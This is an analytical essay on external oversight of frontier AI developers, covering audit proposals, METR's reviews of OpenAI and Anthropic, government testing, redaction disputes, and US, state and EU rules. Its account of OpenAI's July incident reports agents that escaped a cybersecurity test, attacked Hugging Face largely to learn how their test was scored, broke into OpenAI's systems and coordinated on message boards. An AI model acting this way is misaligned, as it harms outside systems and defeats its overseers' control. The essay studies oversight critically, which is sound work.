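Companies now use the word "audit" for anything from a short test to months of work inside their offices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter definition, in which outsiders use deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a leading AI developer's claims about safety and security and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Audits under this definition cover the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions.

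They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves:

1. Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak only about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all leading AI developers.
2. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
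3. At level 3, the auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted. Nobody can do this yet, for technical and organizational reasons.
4. At level 4, also out of reach for now, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

Even a very good audit today can't show that a company isn't hiding something important. A press release about a successful audit should include the level the audit reached.

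Some of the proposal's optimism and most of its warnings come from other industries. Companies already show sensitive information to accountants, product-testing laboratories and the security firms they hire to break into their systems, so confidentiality is a manageable problem. How auditors are paid is a harder problem, as the Gujarat experiment showed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor. They also want a waiting period for people who leave a company to work for its auditor, or the reverse. Finally, they propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. It would be modeled on the US board that oversees public companies' auditors.

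Several of the many people who wrote the proposal work for METR and other evaluators, which would gain work or influence from it. That is a reason to read it critically, though people who have done these reviews also know best how a company can get around one.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who went to OpenAI, raises a more basic objection in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized claims about it that anyone could verify. If auditors rely on private judgment instead, other researchers can't check or improve their methods. Cotra is probably right about that kind of risk, but the objection is weaker for questions that accountants and inspectors already know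 how to handle, such as who can copy the weights or when managers heard about an incident.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI admitted in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR publicly called on AI companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI then asked METR for a review, according to Fortune (2026).

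METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the visit in unusual detail. The team planned to spend two days on site at the end of July. They worked from data that OpenAI supplied, starting with about 285 transcripts. On a second visit, in early August, they learned that OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in. The team pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back in mid-August and gave them a much broader set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which they had already seen. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

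The team concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack, mostly to learn how their test was scored. The wider data makes these numbers more credible, because a sample chosen for signs of a break-in would be a poor guide to what all the agents were doing. OpenAI deserves credit for sharing the data, but the team could not have obtained it without OpenAI's consent.

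OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The team had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, and according to a statement on the cover, OpenAI made no important cuts beyond those noted in the text. The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in public, so the team paraphrased some of the rest.

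The terms also kept several important matters out of the investigation. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, lists most of them in a post about the report:

- Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had used improvised message boards since May and went on breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
- The team did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its planned fixes.
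- They did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before it came out, and did not check its claims.

The public learned a lot about the agents from the investigation but very little about the people supervising them, so it could not show whether OpenAI's managers or its safety committee should have stopped the tests in June.

The team also had too much text to read, with some transcripts running to millions of words or word fragments, so they used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. METR reports that the model often accepted an agent's point of view uncritically and made errors that took the team some time to catch. They did not notice the model lying, but could not be confident that they would have. A team that can choose any model for this work should probably use one from another company for at least part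 of it and compare the results.

Very little at OpenAI seems to have changed because of the review. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day, says the outsiders' assessment informed the company's own analysis. OpenAI had already shut down the main model involved. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of evaluators working inside their companies, but a summer of incidents had pushed them in that direction. The review's clearest achievement is that the public no longer has to rely on OpenAI's account alone.

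### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on its own risks several times, and not all of the reviews have been favorable. In March 2026, METR examined Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage (METR, 2026). METR had the unredacted text and thought it generally presented the evidence clearly.

The next review, in May, was much harsher. Anthropic had assessed the risk of AI speeding up AI research, partly by asking staff how useful they found its models. METR (2026) judged that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion, because the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and people tend to be bad at estimating how much AI helps them. This kind of finding is useful because an outsider with access to the argument can show that it is weak even when nobody can measure the risk.

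METR gained more access to Anthropic in the autumn. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff did the work of about two and a half full-time employees there and held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access." The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported that six people received this access and could use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team.

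This access let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. In the private report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two."

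Anthropic's public statement sounded more certain than the company was, though it was not false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but also concludes that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone reading only the public version could hardly have reached the second conclusion.

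METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Outsiders can't do much to narrow that range because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing evidence, but the public received the findings without most of the reasons, to use the terms applied earlier to surveillance rulings.

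Another limit is that METR's work depends on good relationships with the companies it reviews, even though it takes no payment from them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, METR explains that it therefore set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. After the OpenAI visit, it wrote that not wanting to discourage future invitations had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions in both cases, and few overseers disclose this much about such pressures.

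### The British government's testers

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body funded by taxpayers, so an AI company that dislikes its findings can't cut its budget or close it. It tests models before release when developers agree to provide them.

Developers sometimes refuse to submit their models for testing. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get to test new models from either company, and that Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month. The refusals were not permanent, since the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes a test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Access therefore seems to depend on a company's decision about each model, and a company has most reason to refuse when it is in a hurry or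 expects bad results. Outsiders reading the institute's reports should also ask which recent models the institute never received.

### Who decides what the public reads

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control." OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

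*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies kept seeking this control until at least 5 October, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it doesn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

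Anthropic's exception is serious because new evaluators, who have no reputation yet and want to be invited back, are the least able to resist pressure. If the approval right has no end date, the company could also keep it for as long as it finds convenient.

The promises are more consistent with METR's experience at Anthropic than they may seem. 春夏冬 reported that Anthropic had no veto over METR's risk analysis, and METR published a conclusion that the company might not have liked, but Anthropic had power over the evidence.

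### Why companies set limits

Security is the companies' best argument for limiting outside access. Someone who stole a leading model's weights could remove its safeguards, and every outsider with access is another person a thief could target. The evaluator METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026 and used up its credits, and that others probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data. METR believes that neither group got anything sensitive. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses code names for unreleased models (METR, 2026).

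These are good reasons for evaluators to work on company premises and computers, as the OpenAI team did, but weaker reasons for cutting a written report, which doesn't contain the weights. Working on the institution's computers also has dangers, as the Senate's staff found at the CIA.

Trade secrets are a harder case because an evaluator may need to publish the same facts that a company needs to protect. Anthropic said its cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." If METR had explained in detail why Anthropic's research was speeding up, rivals could have copied the methods, which might have sped up the race that worries METR. But those details are also the best evidence of the size of the risk. Outsiders can't tell how many of the cuts were necessary.

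Reuters' sources described two measures under discussion. One would have company employees watch the evaluators while they work. This might stop a leak, but staff may say less to an evaluator when a colleague is in the room, so interviews should be private. The other would ban evaluators from working at two companies at once. In mid-August, METR had people at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Applying that ban to individuals would be reasonable, but applying it to whole organizations would leave few experienced organizations to choose from and make it harder to compare companies.

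Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team read the most sensitive files, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. Sharing the full report would help most with trade secrets. If a second qualified reader outside the company confirmed that the redacted evidence supported the conclusion, the public would no longer be relying on one evaluator's word.

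The remaining reason is speed, since a thorough review takes weeks and companies want to release models before their rivals do. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it covered. A company could hardly delay every release that long. Brundage and colleagues propose combining occasional deep audits of things that change slowly, such as management, with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after serious incidents. Each finding would also state the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse when those conditions change. This seems workable, provided someone other than the company decides when a change is big enough to make a finding lapse.

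### Scores, money and the right to leave

This table scores the same features as the earlier ones and adds who pays.

| Arrangement | Access | Adversarial counsel | Publication | Veto | Tenure | Who pays | Observed constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | The evaluators, with free use of OpenAI's models | None known |
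| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | METR, with free use of Anthropic's models | None known |
| UK AI Security Institute, tests before release | Partly | No | – | No | Partly | British taxpayers | – |

METR scores three out of ten at OpenAI and four at Anthropic. Its tenure is partial because the companies can't dismiss its staff but can stop inviting them. METR published the limits of its work alongside its findings, so the low scores don't make these reviews theater. They would become theater if a company cited them as proof that its models were safe.

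Free use of a company's models is also a kind of payment. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits, and it could not have read the transcripts in six days without them. OpenAI raised the team's processing limit tenfold over the three visits. Another company could slow an investigation by keeping the limit low.

Direct payment is more worrying. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Stan's outlet, The Next Web, reported that Anthropic was paying the firm and had acknowledged in the same announcement that evaluation should not work this way. Paying evaluators from a shared fund, and having someone other than the company choose them, would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators and companies could still be close in other ways. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*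 (Curi, 2026) notes that some critics have attacked evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement with many supporters in AI safety. A shared outlook is a good reason to use evaluators with different backgrounds, though it doesn't make a finding wrong.

The companies' power to end the arrangement is harder to fix with a contract alone. For its report on several companies, METR offered participants a "silent exit," which let them withdraw without public notice. That may have helped persuade cautious companies to join a pilot. It would be a bad rule in a regular audit, because a company could leave as soon as the evaluator found something serious, and the public would never know the evaluation had taken place.

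## Judging AI laws and government testing

An outside evaluator has to leave when an AI company stops cooperating, but a government can force the company to cooperate and can stop a release. In June 2026 the US government held back two companies' new models within two weeks. The rules it now uses are still secret, so outsiders have to judge the regulator as well as the companies.

### Two companies in two weeks

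On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which called for a voluntary framework under which AI developers would give the government early access to their most capable models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the government would get up to 30 days with a model before the developer gave it to other "trusted partners." A draft in May had allowed 90 days. The order told the NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security to develop classified tests of models' cyberattack abilities and decide which models were capable enough to be covered. It also stated that it did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

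Ten days later the Commerce Department stopped two models under a different law. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* traces this power to a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies. The department told Anthropic to get an export license before sharing Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 with any foreign national, including those living in the United States. Anthropic apparently had no practical way to check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

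MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that NSA reviewers had also raised concerns. The department withdrew the restriction on 30 June, after 18 days. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards by then. Users began to regain access on 1 July.

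OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI's consent was voluntary in name only, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That seems a fair reading, although OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway.

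### A veto with little else around it

The administration finished its framework around 1 August and has not published it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the text under the public records law and sued on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon produced 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). On 30 October, the government refused to release any of 30 key records, despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

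The government had to list the records it withheld, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes that list. It shows the framework as a seven-page Word document. Another 28 records are messages, mostly emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before its release. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI announced its limited launch. Officials were apparently approving individual customers, but outsiders don't know what standard they used.

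Some companies know much more than the public does. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large developers have read the rules, while the administration mostly left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company could therefore build a model without knowing whether the government will want to review it. The government has also reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

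Nobody seems to have had the job of arguing against the June shutdown before it happened. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Someone with that job could have asked whether the same trick worked on other companies' models, and could have pointed out that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, sells its own models. The safeguards may well have been weak enough to justify the shutdown, but outsiders can't check.

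Courts are less able than usual to check these decisions, because the 2018 export law exempts most decisions made under it from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim. Heath argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) that the June order as a whole relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

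Scored the same way as the other overseers, the arrangement gets 2 for its veto and 1 for access, because developers grant access voluntarily and for a limited time. It gets 0 for both adversarial counsel and publication, and 1 for tenure, because companies can't fire the officials who review them but can lobby a president who can. The total is only four out of ten, yet the arrangement has constrained developers more clearly than any AI company's safety board has. It is the opposite of oversight theater, since it restrained two companies but the public can't tell whether it did so for good reasons.

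A second American arrangement has the reverse problem. On 29 September, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord with the White House, and in December they agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must form an internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and should aim to have independent directors review its compliance by the end of January. The promises are public, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports no penalty for missing a deadline. A company could meet the December date by signing a contract with an auditor it chose and pays. If it then cited the contract as proof of safety, the accord would start to look like theater.

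### California, New York and Europe

Other governments have mostly started with disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that AI developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. The two state laws and the EU rules all require some version of this, but only the EU can take a model off the market.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
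|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| What large developers must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same | A summary of training data; under the code, also summaries of safety documents where these help to reduce serious risks |
| What only officials see | Incident reports, normally within 15 days; summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Incident reports within 72 hours; details of who owns the company | Serious incident reports; full safety documents |
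| Who redacts the public version | The company, which must describe and justify its cuts where it safely can | The company | The company |
| Who may inspect | Nobody has a routine right | A new state office receives filings but has no routine right to test models | The EU's AI Office can demand documents and access to the model, and can appoint outside experts |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Not required by the act; the code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
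| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can anyone halt a release? | No | No | Yes, the European Commission |

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer breaks the framework it published. This makes the company's own promises enforceable, but it also rewards vagueness. Suppose one company promises to hold back any model that fails a certain weapons test, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures." If both release a model that failed, only the first has clearly broken its promise.

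The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. These measures could matter more than the published documents, because warnings about a company's internal work mostly have to come from its staff.

New York nearly had a much stronger law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in return for amendments that dropped the ban and brought most of the text close to California's. New York also added an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. If those rules ask for detailed information, the office could learn much more than California does. The office is independent of AI companies, but it is still exposed to state politics because its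 head works under a superintendent chosen by the governor.

The EU's rules are the strongest of the three on paper. They put extra duties on developers of models that could pose "systemic" risks. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risks. If the AI Office evaluates one of these models and finds serious cause for concern, the Commission can tell the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to €300 million if its yearly revenue is €10 billion. In California the same company would risk about $1 million per violation.

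The code of practice fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code came out in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still show that they obey the act. The weak point is publication, because the fullest safety reports go to the AI Office, which has to protect trade secrets, and the public gets summaries that the companies write. The AI Office also belongs to the Commission, which wants to build up Europe's AI industry and can reassign the office's head. The veto should count as "partly" until the Commission has publicly used it against a developer that objected.

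### Would anyone have had to report the July attack?

Goyal and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger a mandatory report under SB 53. The law's "critical safety incidents" mostly involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, and nobody was hurt in this attack. They also include a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. OpenAI's agents broke out during a cybersecurity test.

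A lawyer could argue that a test of hacking skills isn't designed to make a model deceive its developer, so the exception shouldn't apply. But the developer is the first to decide whether it does. Intelligence agencies have the same advantage when they decide which of their own activities are significant enough to report to Congress.

New York's law was not yet in force, and its shorter deadline might not have made any difference. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the two states' definitions together, and both generally require actual harm unless the model deceived its developer. Under the broader EU code, companies should file a first report on serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. But the EU's duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the European market, and it is less clear how they apply to agents in an internal test.

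In October the White House reportedly ordered all AI companies to report security incidents immediately. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) says the penalties are unclear. A rule like that could close the gap if officials can find out about incidents that companies don't report.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major bills on frontier AI, and none is law. This Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce them again. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

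| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Where the regulator sits | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
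| Binding federal safety standards | No | A model needs approval before release | Yes, set by the government |
| Power to stop a model | Yes | Yes, by withholding approval | Yes, including emergency orders almost immediately |
| Covers models used only inside a company | – | – | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The FRONTIER Act has changed since July. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the first version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models. Preserving stronger state laws gives the public a second overseer if the federal one fails.

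Under the MONITOR Act, a model can't be released until the regulator approves it, so a staff shortage at the regulator would delay every company. The FRONTIER Act allows release unless the regulator blocks it, so the same shortage would let risky models through. MONITOR is therefore the safer design, but it would also put the regulator under heavy pressure to approve models it hadn't properly examined.

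SAFE would give evaluators the best access. They would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally, which might have caught the July agents. SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require meaningful human oversight of development. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three and say its biggest problem is delay. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which is several generations of AI models.

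All three have weak tenure protections. The president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at will and, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, could probably also dismiss a regulator working under the Secretary. Courts, states and Congress would therefore need enough information to notice when a new head stops doing the job.

### An AI board modeled on PCLOB

Government agencies also use AI, often in secret. Federal rules in 2024 required agencies to assess AI that affects people's rights or safety, but exempted national security systems. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* proposed creating a body modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), or enlarging PCLOB itself, to oversee those systems.

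The proposal fixes several of PCLOB's faults. In 2023, PCLOB had a budget of $12.3 million and 25 staff, and it identified only one of them as a technologist. Its members, apart from the chair, worked part-time, and only one had ever served a full six years. The new body's members would all work full-time. It would cover every national security use of AI, from the first decision to deploy a system onward. It could see training data, test results and the models themselves, and each agency would have to name a senior official to tell it about new systems. It could recommend that an agency stop using a system, and it would have to seek declassification of its reports.

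This design is excellent on access and publication. But it kept PCLOB's six-year terms without adding any protection against dismissal, and the firings of January 2025 showed that the terms alone did little to keep members in office. The proposal also treats independence from the agencies as the main problem, which was reasonable at the time, but PCLOB turned out to need independence from the president as well.

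A removal limit might survive *Slaughter* because the new body would only investigate and advise, but attaching the body to Congress would be safer. Agencies might be slower to show their secret systems to an arm of Congress, so the law would have to state the right of access clearly. Congress should also drop the quorum rule, at least for publishing, so that one remaining member and the staff could finish a report and release it with the secrets removed.

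### Delay, abuse and expertise

Companies and some analysts object most to the delay that a strong regulator causes. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the June restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. The known delays were short (18 days for Anthropic's models and about 12 for GPT-5.6), but a wait of several months for every release would be serious. A law could limit delays by giving the regulator 30 days to decide, with one extension if it gives written reasons, and letting the company release the model if the regulator doesn't respond in time.

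The risk of political abuse is a stronger objection. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. An administration could also hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. The worry is plausible because the government was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Defense Department's attempt to label the company a supply chain risk. The center concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that the executive branch may need a temporary power to restrict a model.

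*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, suggests how to limit such a power. The Supreme Court held that a state board that had to approve films before anyone could show them must decide quickly, go to court promptly if it wants to ban a film, and prove its case there. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing model weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. A court could hear the secret evidence in private, with a cleared advocate arguing for release. This would slow the government down, but it could still get an emergency order for the first few days.

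This wouldn't stop every abuse, because a president could still find other ways to punish a company, and judges usually defer to the government on national security. But officials would have to give a judge a specific reason and defend it against an opponent.

Regulators also struggle to hire people who understand frontier models. In its comments on a blueprint for federal AI regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that a rule requiring tests before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity." It adds that because there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

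The number of reviews looks manageable. If five companies each released six major models a year, and each review took 30 days, the regulator would do 30 reviews a year, with two or three under way at once on average. It might need a few excellent teams rather than thousands of inspectors. Testing models that companies use internally would add much more work, because companies change those constantly. The government would also have to pay staff closer to what AI companies pay. Private assessors can pay more, but it matters who hires them. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also reports an objection from the industry group NetChoice that the audits in an earlier House draft could expose trade secrets.

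### One change for each design

The most useful change is often small because each design already has some of what it needs. The White House could publish its framework without a new law, and New York can probably make its change through the new office's rules.

| Design | Change that would help most | Why |
|---|---|---|
| US arrangement of 2026 | Publish the framework, and the reasons for each restriction within 30 days | The government has shown it can stop a model, but outsiders can't tell whether it should have |
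| SB 53 | Require a report whenever a model breaks into a system without permission, even if nobody is hurt | The July attack did not trigger a report |
| RAISE Act | Require companies to give the state office unredacted copies of what they publish | Someone outside the company could check the cuts |
| EU rules | Have the AI Office publish its own conclusions about each model it evaluates, by a fixed date | The public now depends on summaries that companies write |
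| FRONTIER Act | Have the regulator assign the testers and pay them from a shared fund | Companies couldn't shop around for a lenient one |
| MONITOR Act | Require a quick court hearing, with a cleared advocate, whenever the regulator refuses a model | A power to approve every release is the easiest to abuse |
| SAFE AI Act | Send in the evaluators within three months | Eighteen months is too long to wait for its best feature |
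| PCLOB-style board for AI | Attach it to Congress | The president couldn't silence it by dismissing its members |
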